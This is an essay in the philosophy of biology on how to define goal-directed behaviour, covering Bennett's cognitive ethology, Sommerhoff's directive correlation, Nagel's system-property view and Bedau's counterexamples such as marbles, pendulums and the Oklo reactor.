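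In *Cognitive ethology* (1983), Bennett applied this method to an animal that always makes the same movement when it detects a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. Testing whether its goal is to escape from leopards requires other signs of a leopard, and situations where escape takes a different movement. The animal may need several trials to learn what the new signs mean. If it gets away in these cases too, the hypothesis about leopards explains behaviour that a rule linking the smell to the movement does not.

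To find out whether the cat is crouching for the mouse or the cream, an experimenter has to change what the crouching might depend on. Putting cream beside the cat would only confirm that it drinks cream. The experimenter could instead plug the hole and let the cat inspect it, or remove the smell of mice, and see whether the cat leaves. The next step would be to fill or empty the bowl in the kitchen while the cat can see it. If the cat leaves when there is no prospect of a mouse, but stays whether or not there is cream in the kitchen, its crouching depends on the mouse and not on the cream. So the complete list of what the cat would do did contain a difference. The revised definition missed it because it covered only what the cat would do if a mouse or some cream appeared.

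The cat has to be able to notice the change. Bennett pointed out that no animal always does what would bring it food. If he decided to feed an animal only when it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, it would go hungry. An explanation by goals must therefore refer to circumstances that the animal has what he called "registered". Anyone who wants a reductive definition has to explain registering without using the idea of purpose. In simple cases this may be easy, since the smell of a mouse can change the state of the cat's brain whether or not the cat has any thoughts about mice.

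The same method can put the stages of a hunt in order. If a hungry cat is given a dead mouse and eats it without trying to kill it, this suggests that the cat normally kills in order to eat. But well-fed cats often kill mice and leave them uneaten, so in those hunts eating can hardly be the reason for killing. The general rule, which uses no word for purpose, is that one outcome is a means to another if the animal skips the first when it can get the second without it. This corresponds to Bennett's idea, based on the work of the philosopher Charles Taylor, that an animal whose goal is to eat kills when killing would lead to eating and climbs when climbing would.

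Eating need not be the final goal. In sham-feeding experiments, swallowed food drains out through a tube before the animal can digest it, and the animal eats far more than usual. Its feeding seems to depend on food's effects in the gut as well as on chewing and swallowing.

Barandiaran and Rama also consider how behaviour ends. On their account, genuine goal-directed behaviour starts in relation to a goal, adjusts to disturbances, and then ends in success, continues, or gives way to something else in a way that makes sense given the goal. A cat that lands on a mouse and immediately bites it has finished the pounce but not the hunt. Looking at how behaviour ends is helpful, but their conditions refer to goals, so they do not give the reductive definition Braithwaite wanted.

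Sometimes no available change in circumstances will show which of two stages is the goal. Bennett imagines a monkey, Tom, whose call sends another monkey, Sam, into the trees. Tom may want Sam to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or he may only want Sam to climb. If climbing is the only thing monkeys ever do about leopards, Tom will behave the same way in either case. We can tell the two hypotheses apart only if a leopard sometimes makes it appropriate for Sam to do something else, such as freeze or hide in the grass, and Tom calls then too.

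Even that is not enough, because everything Sam does about a leopard has the same result: it does not eat him. Tom may simply want Sam to stay alive. Bennett concludes that the information would need several different uses. He invents an object that the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If Sam learns of one from Tom's call, the things he might do in response share no single benefit.

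Outcomes that always occur together may also stop doing so when somebody changes the conditions that connect them. For example, a heater that keeps the gas in a sealed, rigid tank at 20°C also keeps its pressure steady, because at a fixed volume the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature multiplied by the amount of gas. If somebody lets out a tenth of the gas, the pressure falls. A heater that regulates temperature will still keep the gas at 20°C, but one that regulates pressure will have to warm the remaining gas to about 53°C.

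### What the behaviour is suited to

The problem with the cream suggests a simpler repair, which is to ask what difference the crouching makes. Suppose the cat catches 60% of the mice that come out while it is crouching at the hole, but would catch only 10% from the sofa. If somebody puts cream down, the cat gets it every time from either place, so crouching doesn't improve its chance of getting cream. We could therefore say that behaviour is directed at an outcome only if it makes that outcome more likely than some other behaviour open to the animal would.

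This requirement rules out cream as the goal, and it seems to do so for the right reason. Crouching does not help the cat get cream, even though the cat is suited to getting it. But crouching by a hole in a dusty corner does make the cat more likely to get dusty. We therefore also need to know whether the crouching depends on the dust, which we can test by sweeping the floor and seeing whether the cat still crouches there. The two requirements work better together than separately.

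The goal still can't be narrowed down to "a mouse". Crouching at a hole works equally well for catching voles, and a cat that hears a vole will wait for it in the same way. It would be reasonable to conclude that the cat is after small animals that live in holes.

The requirement is less useful for telling apart the stages of a hunt, since a position that helps the cat eat a mouse also helps it pounce on the mouse and kill it. It doesn't distinguish the goal of catching flies from that of catching small dark things, because the same snap catches both. It also doesn't help identify the goal of Ehring's bird, whose attacks make killing somewhat more likely and wounding much more likely.

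### Goals that remain indeterminate

Some of these questions may have no answer. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, shows that if we had only a single act to go on, we could make it fit almost any desire by choosing which beliefs to attribute to the animal. An animal that climbs a tree might want warmth and think there is a fire up there, want food and think the treetop is edible, or want a mate and think one is in the branches.

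Observing many episodes narrows the choice. Bennett assumes that an animal's basic desires stay the same or change slowly, unless something we can observe has changed them, as when it has just eaten its fill. He also assumes that its beliefs depend in some regular way on what it senses. A cat's years of watching holes, in houses with and without mice, give us much more evidence than one hour of crouching.

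Bennett uses the same approach for the animal that snaps at flies and bark. If it catches flies in several other ways but ignores bark in all other circumstances, it is after flies and snaps at the bark that blows past by mistake. Its behaviour gives us a reason to attribute this mistake without examining its internal workings or ancestry. If the animal never has anything else to do with flies or bark, Bennett says, we might consult facts about its health or evolution, say that it is after something small and dark, or admit that we cannot decide. He agrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that when no evidence could favour one of two such descriptions, no hidden fact makes either the right one.

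In the case of the fly, it is easy to accept that the animal's goal is no more specific than catching something small and dark, since its behaviour would be the same either way. The same answer is weak for the cat, because its crouching depends on mice in a way that it doesn't depend on cream. Tugby's baby is less clear. Parents who wake up try milk, then a cuddle if that fails, which is a fair test. If only milk would have stopped the crying, there is a good case that the baby was crying for milk. If anything comforting would have stopped it, his goal may have been no more specific than comfort.

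Bennett also restricts which behaviour should be explained by goals. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, a rule linking the chemical to the movement covers everything it does, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. This restriction prevents us from inventing goals that we could never tell apart. But it fits badly with the hope of counting machines as goal-directed, because a thermostat also follows one simple rule.

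It is harder to accept that a system's goal is indeterminate when its inner workings seem to favour one description. Suppose a machine moves three posts until the distances between them are equal. The angles of the triangle they form will then be equal too, and no experiment can produce a triangle with only one of these properties. If a goal is implicit, consisting only in the outcome that behaviour reaches and maintains, the machine has one goal that we can describe in two ways. If the goal is explicit, it may matter whether the machine measures distances or angles, which we can find out only by examining its inner workings.

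## Goal-directedness as a property of a system's organization

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), defined goal-directedness by how the parts of a system depend on one another and on their surroundings. Nagel later called this the system-property view. Their definitions suit the many processes inside a body that don't involve one thing moving toward another, as a hunting cat or a homing torpedo does. For example, the share of water in human blood stays near 90% because the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it.

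### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Sommerhoff regarded adaptation in living things as a kind of appropriateness: a response is appropriate if it suits the circumstances, given the goal. He wanted to say what makes such a fit more than luck, and his answer was that something earlier shapes both the response and the circumstances. His definition, which Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, quotes in full, involves four events or states of affairs:

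- The **coenetic variable** (from the Greek for "common"), *c*, is the earlier event, at time *t₀*.
- The **environment**, *E*, is the situation at a later time, *t₁*.
- The **response**, *R*, is what the animal or machine does at *t₁*.
- The **focal condition**, *G*, is the goal, at a still later time, *t₂*.

The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to *G*, if two conditions hold over some range of values that *c* could have taken. First, any change in *c* within the range would change both *E* and *R*. Second, the resulting pair of values of *E* and *R* would always lead to *G*. Suppose *E = f(c)* and *R = g(c)*, and *G* follows exactly when *R = h(E)*. The second condition is then that *g(c) = h(f(c))* for every *c* in the range.

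In an invented example, every aircraft moves clockwise around an anti-aircraft gun by one degree a second. A tracking device measures an aircraft's bearing at *t₀*, the gun fires three seconds later, and the shell takes another five seconds to arrive.

| Bearing at *t₀* (*c*) | Bearing when the gun fires (*E*) | Gun's aim (*R*) | Bearing when the shell arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 13° | 18° | 18° |
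| 20° | 23° | 28° | 28° |
| 30° | 33° | 38° | 38° |

The gun must point five degrees ahead of the aircraft to hit it, so a hit requires *R = E* + 5. All three pairs satisfy this equation. The same positions and aims can form six other pairs, such as an aircraft at 13° and an aim of 38°, and all six miss. The aim is therefore directively correlated with the aircraft's position, and the focal condition is a hit.

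A gun that always points at 28° would also hit the second aircraft. But its aim would have been the same if the aircraft had started somewhere else, so it fails the first condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded guns in 1943 because reaching a goal is not "intrinsic" to a gun's performance, but they did not explain the word. Sommerhoff's definition gives a clearer reason, which concerns the whole arrangement more than the gun. The same gun takes part in a directive correlation while a tracker controls it, and stops doing so when somebody disconnects the tracker.

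The requirement that no other pairs lead to *G* excludes responses that don't affect whether *G* occurs. Suppose a searchlight follows an aircraft while other batteries fill the sky with shells. The aircraft would be shot down no matter where the light pointed, so turning the light is not directed at bringing the aircraft down. Taken literally, the requirement is too strict, since a shell that bursts close to an aircraft can destroy it, and aims of 18° and 18.1° would both succeed. The values chosen must be far enough apart that a mismatched pair would not lead to *G*.

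The definition does not require feedback. Nobody can steer the shell once it has left the gun, but the aim counts as directed at a hit. A snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to correct, also counts as goal-directed because the frog's position just before the strike determines both where the frog is during the strike and where the snake aims. Regulation also fits the definition. In Wallenmaier's example, a rise in the outside temperature tends to warm the inside of the body but also increases sweating, so the internal temperature stays normal. The sweating could start before the inside of the body has warmed, so it need not be correcting an error.

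### Nagel's system of parts

Nagel acknowledged a heavy debt to Sommerhoff. His own definition replaces the single response with any number of parts that can compensate for one another. Its elements, as Tugby sets them out, are these:

- *S* is the system, and *E* is its environment.
- *G* is a state that *S* has or could have.
- *A*, *B*, *C* and so on are the parts of *S* on which *G* depends. The state variables *Aₓ*, *Bᵧ* and *C_z* give the condition of each part, and together they give the state of *S*.
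- A **primary variation** is a change in one variable that would take *S* out of *G* if the other variables stayed the same.

A system *S* is directively organized towards a state *G* if, when a primary variation within a certain range occurs, the other parts change in a way that keeps *S* in *G* or moves it back towards *G*. Nagel added a variable for the environment to include disturbances from outside the system.

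Wallenmaier illustrates the scheme with a system of three variables, each of which can be 1, 2 or 3. The system is in *G* when all three are equal, so only three of the 27 possible states are *G*-states: (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3). If the system is at (2, 2, 2) and the first variable rises to 3, the system will leave *G* unless the other two also rise to 3. Compensation can therefore take the system to a different *G*-state instead of undoing the disturbance.

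Nagel's best-known example is the water in the blood. Suppose a person's blood contains 4,500 grams of water and 500 grams of everything else, so it is 90% water, and let *G* be any share of water between 89.5% and 90.5%. At rest, the muscles release 100 grams of water an hour and the kidneys remove 100. The muscles can release up to 400 grams an hour, and the kidneys can remove between 50 and 800. These figures are invented, as are those in the table, which are all in grams an hour.

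| Situation | Water from outside | Muscles release | Kidneys remove | Change in the blood's water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Drinking, no compensation | +500 | 100 | 100 | +500 |
| Drinking, with compensation | +500 | 50 | 550 | 0 |
| Muscles release more, no compensation | 0 | 300 | 100 | +200 |
| Muscles release more, with compensation | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Heavy sweating, no compensation | −600 | 100 | 100 | −600 |
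| Heavy sweating, greatest possible compensation | −600 | 400 | 50 | −250 |

Drinking is a primary variation that comes from the environment. If the organs did not respond, the blood would be 90.9% water after an hour, which is outside *G*. Instead, the muscles release less water and the kidneys remove more, which together cancel the extra 500 grams. A disturbance can also start in one of the system's parts. If the muscles begin to release 300 grams an hour and the kidneys do not adjust, the blood leaves *G* during the second hour. The kidneys can prevent this by removing 300 grams an hour as well. The system cannot fully compensate for heavy sweating. Even with both organs at their limits, the blood loses 250 grams an hour and falls to 88.9% water after two hours.

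The table doesn't show how compensation begins. According to Bedau, only the concentration of water in the blood directly controls how fast the kidneys and muscles work. That concentration must therefore change slightly before either organ responds. If *G* were exactly 90%, the system would have to leave *G* before it could compensate. The difficulty disappears if *G* is a narrow band, or if the system only has to head back to *G*.

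Nagel left open what makes the parts compensate, which could be hormones, nerves or levers. An experimenter can discover that the blood returns to about 90% water after a drink without knowing that the kidneys are responsible. Tugby thinks this matters for anyone who, like Nagel, explains a part's function by its contribution to a goal of the whole system. An experimenter who had to know the kidneys' functions to identify the system's goal, and the goal to identify their functions, could identify neither.

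### Degrees of organization

The kidneys and muscles in the example can balance any gain of up to 800 grams an hour and any loss of up to 350, a range of 1,150 grams. An animal whose muscles could release 700 grams an hour would balance losses of up to 650, so it would stay in *G* during the heavy sweating, and its range would be 1,450 grams. Nagel proposed that such a range, if somebody could measure it, would give a system's "degree of directive organization". He required only that the range contain more than one value, so he did not have to set an arbitrary number of disturbances that a system must absorb before it has a goal.

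The size of the range depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A person who sweats heavily gets thirsty and drinks. If drinking counts as part of the environment, the system cannot compensate for the loss of 600 grams an hour. If *S* includes thirst and the search for water, a person who lives near a tap can easily replace the lost water. Nagel's scheme can describe both systems, but there is no single answer to how well organized the person is.

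A more highly organized system is also not obviously more goal-directed. An experienced burglar can get past more kinds of lock than a beginner, but the beginner may be just as set on getting in. Ability and determination are harder to separate in organs, because a kidney's "effort" seems to be nothing more than what it can do. Nagel's measure therefore seems to suit organs and machines better than people, although he wanted one account for all of them.

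Wallenmaier objected that Sommerhoff and Nagel described only perfect regulators, in which a disturbance within a given range always produces exactly the right compensation. Hormones travel through the bloodstream and may not all reach their target, and even nerves do not transmit every signal, so a real organ compensates only with a certain probability. He also objected that Sommerhoff's definition cannot distinguish a system that copes with two values of a disturbance from one that copes with 25.

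His remedy was to measure disturbances in bits, the unit of information theory. Eight equally likely outside temperatures amount to three bits, since 2³ = 8. He defined a regulator's efficiency as

*efficiency = 1 − (variety that gets through with the controller) / (variety that gets through without it)*.

Suppose that without its controller, an incubator would pass all eight outside temperatures, or three bits of variety, on to the eggs. If the controller keeps the inside at a single temperature, no variety gets through, and the efficiency is 100%. If the outside temperature still determines which of two equally likely temperatures the eggs have, one of the three bits gets through, and the efficiency is about 67%. Two regulators can both be 100% efficient although one blocks three bits and the other six, so Wallenmaier multiplied the efficiency by the variety that reaches the controller.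 If all three bits reach it, the perfect incubator scores 3 and the imperfect one scores 2.

Systems that deal with different disturbances, such as a kidney and a thermostat, can be compared in bits but not in grams or degrees. However, the score depends on how finely one divides the disturbances. Counting half-degrees would turn eight temperatures into 16, and three bits into four. Wallenmaier expected the variety a channel transmits to level off as the units became finer, because finer units also add noise, but he was unsure whether this would work for continuous quantities. The score also depends on how often each disturbance occurs. The same incubator would score lower in a place where the weather hardly changes, although it could protect the eggs from a frost just as well.

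### The three views Nagel compared in 1977

Nagel returned to the subject in March 1977, in two John Dewey Lectures at Columbia University. He compared three accounts of what makes a process goal-directed.

On the intentional view, the model for all goal-directedness is a person who has a goal in mind and acts to achieve it. Nagel saw that this avoids backward causation, but he thought it unsuitable as a general account, because protozoa, plants, organs and machines have no intentions. Andrew Woodfield had tried to cover such cases by appealing to inner states analogous to wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole turns into a frog because of its genetic material, which does not resemble a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha agrees about the tadpole, but adds that Woodfield could still be right that biologists who attribute goals are to some extent describing organisms as if they were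 people.

Ernst Mayr, who held the program view, called a process teleonomic if a program guides it to an endpoint. By a program he mainly meant instructions in DNA that natural selection has accumulated. For example, the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach water with more oxygen. The program exists before the process starts, so the future has no influence on the present. Mayr called a program "open" if an animal's experience can modify it and "closed" if it can't. He thought that negative feedback makes a process more precise but does not make it goal-directed.

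Nagel had several objections:

1. Control by a program is not sufficient. When a doctor taps below the kneecap, the leg kicks. Inherited instructions lay down this reflex, but Nagel did not regard the kick as goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, gives the reason: the reflex is not persistent.
2. The distinction between open and closed programs is clear enough in outline, but very hard to apply to actual cases.
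3. Mayr excluded processes that run automatically under physical laws, which he called teleomatic. Applied consistently, this would also exclude the working of a clock, which he wanted to include.
4. Nobody can observe the program when judging that an animal has a goal, so the judgement must rest on something else. Nagel considered such judgements reliable, and looked for what they rest on in behaviour.

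The knee jerk is a less decisive example than it seems, because the same reflex helps people stay standing. When a standing person's knee begins to give way, the thigh muscle stretches, and the reflex tightens the muscle and helps to straighten the leg. The kick in the doctor's surgery serves no purpose because the patient is sitting with one leg hanging free. Mayr could say that the reflex has a goal which the doctor's tap prevents it from serving. Nagel could answer that only the larger system that keeps a person upright has a goal, and that the reflex is one of its parts. Nagel's answer seems reasonable, but it requires us to decide which system the reflex belongs to before we can classify it.

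Philosophers disagree about Nagel's fourth objection, the one that mattered most to him. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agreed with Nagel that we attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine a program that controls it. Okasha replied that how we recognize goals does not settle what they are. For example, people recognized water by its look and taste for thousands of years before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, but it does not follow that having a certain look and taste is what makes something water.

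The reply is right as far as it goes, but it also raises a problem for Nagel's own definition, in which a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organized. Nobody who watches a man drink a glass of water can see his kidneys compensate. Nagel could say that a blood test will show the result, but this again concerns how people find out about the compensation. If being hidden from view counts against Mayr's program, it should also count to some extent against the organization that Nagel's definition relies on.

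Okasha has doubts about the notion of a genetic program and does not conclude that Mayr was right. Mayr's definition of a program also still uses the word "end". Garson suggests a reading that might remove the word, on which a process is teleonomic if it follows a certain course because a representation of that course, other than a thought in a mind, helps to control it. This reading needs an account of how DNA represents anything, and inner representations of goals faced the same problem.

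Nagel did not have to reject programs altogether because, as Suppes points out, the program view and the system-property view are consistent. A thermostat with a small computer satisfies both, since it compensates for cold weather by running a program. The two views differ only on systems that have a program but don't compensate, such as the knee jerk as Nagel saw it, and systems that compensate without a program, such as a thermostat made of a metal strip and a valve. Nagel's view seems better for the second kind, since both thermostats keep the room warm in the same circumstances.

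Nagel's arguments of 1977 rely on people's judgements about which processes have goals, but he was more cautious in a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes. Before Newton, people thought that stones fall and smoke rises because they seek their natural places, and physicists later reclassified both movements. Nagel considered it an open question whether the current line between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. The classification might sometimes depend on how people look at a system, in which case a disagreement about the knee jerk may not have a right answer.

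### Absent objects, failures and rival goals

The system-property view avoids the difficulty about missing goal-objects when the goal is a state of the system itself, such as the amount of water in the blood. But a cat hunting at an empty hole has no mouse to match its position to, so Sommerhoff's definition has no value for the environmental variable. Nagel's scheme can be applied if *G* is the state of having caught a mouse, but the cat will not reach that state however it adjusts. For pursuit, the difficulty about missing objects therefore becomes the difficulty about goals that are never reached.

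Nagel's view has that second difficulty in a milder form. During the heavy sweating, the blood falls below 89.5% water, but the system is still organized towards 90% because it would have compensated for smaller losses. A system can therefore fail once and still have its goal, which Braithwaite's original definition did not allow. Sommerhoff's definition is stricter than Nagel's because it requires the actual response, as well as the merely possible ones, to lead to the focal condition. If the shell misses because the pilot swerves after the gun has fired, then by this definition the aim was not directed at a hit. Neither Nagel's definition nor Sommerhoff's covers somebody who tries to square the circle, because no adjustment would bring success.

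Bedau observes that a defective system may be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. If damaged kidneys keep the blood at 93% water and return it to 93% after every disturbance, Nagel's definition makes 93% the goal, although most people would say that the kidneys are failing to keep the blood at 90%. In a fever, the body maintains a higher temperature than usual, and the definition correctly makes that temperature the goal, since physiologists say that the body's set point has risen. Nagel's definition does not distinguish the two cases.

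Sommerhoff's definition removes part of the difficulty about multiple goals. The cat's crouching at the mousehole does not vary with the cream, so the two are not directively correlated. But Wallenmaier notes that neither Sommerhoff nor Nagel restricted what may count as *G*. Catching the mouse, eating it and leaving one mouse fewer in the house all still qualify. Tugby, however, finds one restriction in Nagel, who said that *G* must be distinctive of the system and not merely accidental. But several states can be equally distinctive, and choosing between them may require already knowing what the system is for.

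Even Nagel's example of water in the blood has this problem. When people drink or sweat, the share of water in their blood and the concentration of dissolved salts usually change together, and the same adjustments correct both. But a salty meal raises the concentration of salts without the blood losing water, and it still makes a person thirsty and causes the kidneys to hold back water. The body regulates water mainly in response to the concentration of salts, so the 90% water content that Nagel took for the goal may largely be a side effect.

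## Marbles and pendulums that meet the definitions

A marble in a round bowl comes to rest at the bottom. It gets there from any point on the side, so its behaviour is plastic, and it rolls back whenever somebody knocks it away, so its behaviour is also persistent. A pendulum that loses energy to friction behaves similarly. After a gust of wind from any direction, the bob's swings get smaller until it hangs motionless at its lowest point. Hardly anyone would say that the marble or the pendulum has a goal. The example of the dog pawing at a closed door suggested that the definitions exclude some goal-directed behaviour, and these examples suggest that they also include the behaviour of things without goals.

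Bedau uses the term "equilibrium systems" for systems that tend towards a steady state. Some of them have goals, including the kidneys and muscles that keep the blood at about 90% water, so a definition of goal-directedness cannot exclude them all. It needs a condition that the kidneys and muscles meet and the marble does not.

Nagel acknowledged in 1977 that plasticity and persistence belong to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He refused to call all these processes goal-directed, because the term would then apply to nearly everything and no longer distinguish anything.

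Bedau gives three objections to another possible view, that an equilibrium system has a goal only if people care about the state it returns to. This view would explain why an engine has a goal and a marble doesn't, since factory owners care how fast an engine runs and few people care where a marble stops. Bedau objects first that there would have been no goals before there were people. Second, undiscovered species would have no goals, since nobody takes an interest in what they do. Third, somebody might care whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl, perhaps because of a bet, without giving the marble a goal.

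### Orthogonality and the Watt governor

Nagel's solution, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be "orthogonal", or independent of one another. Within certain limits, the laws of nature must allow any value of one variable to occur at the same moment as any value of the others.

He illustrated this with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine spins a shaft with two weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. If somebody disconnects the governor, the arms can be close together or far apart whether the engine is turning 50 times a minute or 100, because no law of nature connects the spread of the arms with the speed of the engine.

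The force that restores a pendulum can't vary independently of its displacement. If a one-kilogram bob is 10 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of 1.7 newtons, and at 30 degrees with 4.9 newtons. Under the laws of mechanics, no other pull from gravity is possible for the same bob at the same angle and in the same place. The same is true of a marble on the side of a bowl.

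Tugby reports Garson's view that conditions like orthogonality gave the theory a "mechanistic" turn. A marble is the same all the way through, whereas a steam engine has distinct parts that do different things. An observer can test for plasticity and persistence without knowing about the parts, but testing for orthogonality requires taking the engine apart, or at least knowing what would happen if someone did.

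Nagel's condition also refers to the *known* laws of nature. He accepted that if a law connected the governor's arms with the engine's speed, the engine and governor would no longer count as goal-directed. He also accepted that before Newton the behaviour of a pendulum "might very well have counted as goal-directed". Babcock (2023) quotes this concession against him in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, while *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* defends it as an honest admission about the state of science. But pendulums did not change when Newton published his laws, so it is odd to say that they stopped being goal-directed. Nagel could have avoided this by referring to the actual laws, whether or not anyone knows them. Anyone before Newton who thought pendulums were goal-directed would then have been wrong.

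### Bedau's six versions of the condition

Okasha calls orthogonality "somewhat obscure", and it is obscure partly because Nagel did not say exactly which variables must be independent. In 1992, Bedau examined six versions of the condition and looked for a case that each would misclassify.

The most straightforward version requires that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an idealized pendulum, but Bedau describes two slightly more complicated pendulums that meet the requirement, though neither has a goal. The rubber pendulum hangs from a stretched rubber band, which shortens when the air around it warms. If the band shrinks from 100 centimetres to 90, the sideways force on a one-kilogram bob that is 10 centimetres off centre rises from about 0.98 newtons to 1.09. Predicting how the bob will move therefore requires knowing both gravity and the temperature,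 and neither can be worked out from the other. The balloon pendulum hangs from a balloon that rises and sinks with the air pressure, which slightly changes the pull of gravity on the bob.

Air resistance affects nearly every real pendulum, and a marble may wear away or sit in a bowl rocked by waves. So the condition excludes only idealized systems, which hardly exist.

A defender can reply that temperature and air pressure do not help bring the bob back. Only gravity does, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help restore the water in the blood. The next version therefore requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. Bedau's counterexample is a magnetic pendulum, with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back to its lowest point, but adding a magnet does not give the pendulum a goal. The requirement also seems to exclude Nagel's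 own example, since a Watt governor corrects the engine's speed only by changing the flow of steam.

Requiring the restoring variables to be coordinated as well as independent might exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism merely happen to pull the same way. But this condition would also exclude the kidneys and muscles. In Nagel's simplified system, each organ responds directly only to the concentration of water in the blood, and neither responds to the other. If responding to the same concentration counts as coordination, the magnetic pendulum also qualifies, because gravity and the magnet both act according to where the bob is. Bedau adds that some complex equilibrium systems without goals have coordinated restoring variables.

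The fourth version requires the restoring variables to be independent of the *deflecting* variables, which push the system away from its steady state, rather than of one another. If a steady wind pushes a bob to one side, the bob settles where the force pulling it back exactly balances the wind, so the two forces are not independent. This rules out the rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums, but it also rules out nearly everything that has a goal. If someone drinks an extra 500 grams of water, healthy kidneys and muscles compensate for 500 grams. A system can be persistent only if its response depends on the disturbance, so the condition contradicts the definition it was meant to complete.

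Woodfield had made this criticism in 1976, and Nagel answered it by adding an exception. The deflecting and restoring variables must be independent *apart from* the balance the system itself brings about. The Watt governor was meant to illustrate this. The arms and the engine's speed depend on each other while the governor is attached, but this is because of how the engine is built, and the dependence disappears when somebody detaches it.

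Bedau replies that if somebody shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, a marble five centimetres from the centre no longer rolls back. The balance between deflecting and restoring forces therefore depended on the bowl's structure as well as the laws of nature, just as in the steam engine. The same argument applies to a pendulum, whose string can be cut.

The comparison is not quite fair to Nagel. When somebody unhitches the governor, its arms still have some spread and the engine some speed, and each can vary without the other. When somebody shatters the bowl, the push from its sloping side no longer exists, so it cannot vary independently of the marble's position. A defender of Nagel could insist that both variables must still exist after they are separated.

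But other equilibrium systems satisfy even this stricter condition. Suppose a pipe joins two identical water tanks at the bottom, and the water stands at 50 centimetres in both. If somebody adds enough water to raise the left-hand tank to 70 centimetres, water flows through the pipe until both tanks stand at 60. With the pipe closed, each tank could have any water level, whatever the level in the other. The levels depend on each other only because of the pipe, as the arms and the engine do because of their connection. The tanks also fit the rest of Nagel's scheme, with equal levels as the goal-state, since a change in one part leads to a compensating change in the other, yet few people would say that the goal of the tanks is to be level.

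The last version requires that the causal connection between the deflecting and the restoring variables not be "simple and direct", an idea Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. The connection seems direct in a marble and indirect in a guided missile or a woodpecker searching for grubs. To show that complexity is not enough, Bedau describes a very complicated pendulum that still has no goal. It hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, and its steel bob swings above an electromagnet. The pendulum is attached to the bob of another pendulum, inside a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall drives the generator that powers the electromagnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the chamber's temperature, and so the length of the rubber band.

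The example is convincing as a pendulum without a goal, but most of its complexity lies outside the connection between the disturbance and the response. The traffic changes the length of the band, but a displacement of the bob does not change the traffic, and the magnet still pulls directly on the bob. If a camera tracked the bob and increased the current whenever the bob strayed further from the centre, the complexity would lie within that connection, and many people would agree that the apparatus had the goal of keeping the bob in place. This apparatus would also be much simpler than the version with the bridge and the waterfall. The kind of connection therefore seems to matter more than its complexity. A thermostat made of a metal strip and a valve supports this, because hardly any connection could be simpler.

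### Whether negative feedback excludes the marble

The camera and the electromagnet form a feedback system, so a natural next step is to require negative feedback. Tugby thinks marbles and pendulums clearly lack it. He thinks feedback complements Nagel's condition, because it is one mechanism by which variables that the laws of nature leave independent can come to depend on each other.

It is less clear whether the marble lacks feedback under the definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave in 1943, which required the "margin of error" to control behaviour. A round bowl pushes a marble back harder when it is five centimetres from the bottom than when it is one centimetre away. The marble's distance from the bottom affects how it moves, and its movement changes the distance. The definition also mentions signals from the goal, but without an explanation of what counts as a signal, one could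 say that the slope under the marble provides them.

The engineers' test separates the cases better. It requires the returning influence to control energy that it does not supply. Someone who pushes a five-gram marble four centimetres up the side of a bowl gives it about two thousandths of a joule, and that same energy brings it back down. The arms of a Watt governor need only a little energy to move a valve that controls the full power of the steam. The test excludes the marble, the simple pendulum, the rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums, and the two tanks. It even excludes the pendulum with the waterfall, because the bob's position does not control how much power the electromagnet receives. It includes the steam engine, the thermostat and the kidneys.

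This is a better result than any of the six versions of Nagel's condition achieved. Bedau still expected definitions based on feedback to fail in a similar way, and at least one natural system supports him. About two billion years ago, a uranium deposit at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, worked as a nuclear reactor. Groundwater in the rock slowed the neutrons enough to keep a chain reaction going. The heat drove the water off, which stopped the reaction, and when the rock cooled the water came back. The water controlled the release of nuclear energy that it did not supply, much as a thermostat controls a furnace. If the thermostat has a goal because of its feedback, then so did the deposit. Some people will accept this, but anyone who thinks the deposit had no goal must conclude that negative feedback is not sufficient for goal-directedness either.

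Okasha judges that no version of the system-property view has excluded cases like the marble while also identifying a single goal and allowing for failure. The energy test helps with the marble, but not with missing goal-objects or a snake's single uncorrected strike. Bedau concluded that the missing element is the value of what the system does, which is not a feature of its organization.

### Goal-directed to a low degree

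These attempts to exclude the marble assume that it has no goal. Tugby wonders whether defenders of the definitions should have accepted it as goal-directed to a low degree, since Braithwaite and Nagel already treated plasticity and persistence as matters of degree. The marble returns to the bottom only from within the bowl, while a homing missile can cope with a much wider range of conditions. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted something similar in 1950, when they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of purposeful things, although the compass would not have counted under the rules of their 1943 paper.

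The reply is attractive because it needs no extra condition, but it does need a measure that puts the marble near the bottom of the scale. The range of disturbances a system can overcome does not reliably do this. A marble recovers from a push in any direction as long as it stays within the rim, and a bigger bowl gives it a bigger range. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be knocked to any of 64 places and always rolls back to the centre. In Wallenmaier's units, the bowl blocks six bits of variety. The incubator that protected its eggs perfectly from eight outside temperatures blocked only three, so by this measure the marble in its bowl is twice as goal-directed.

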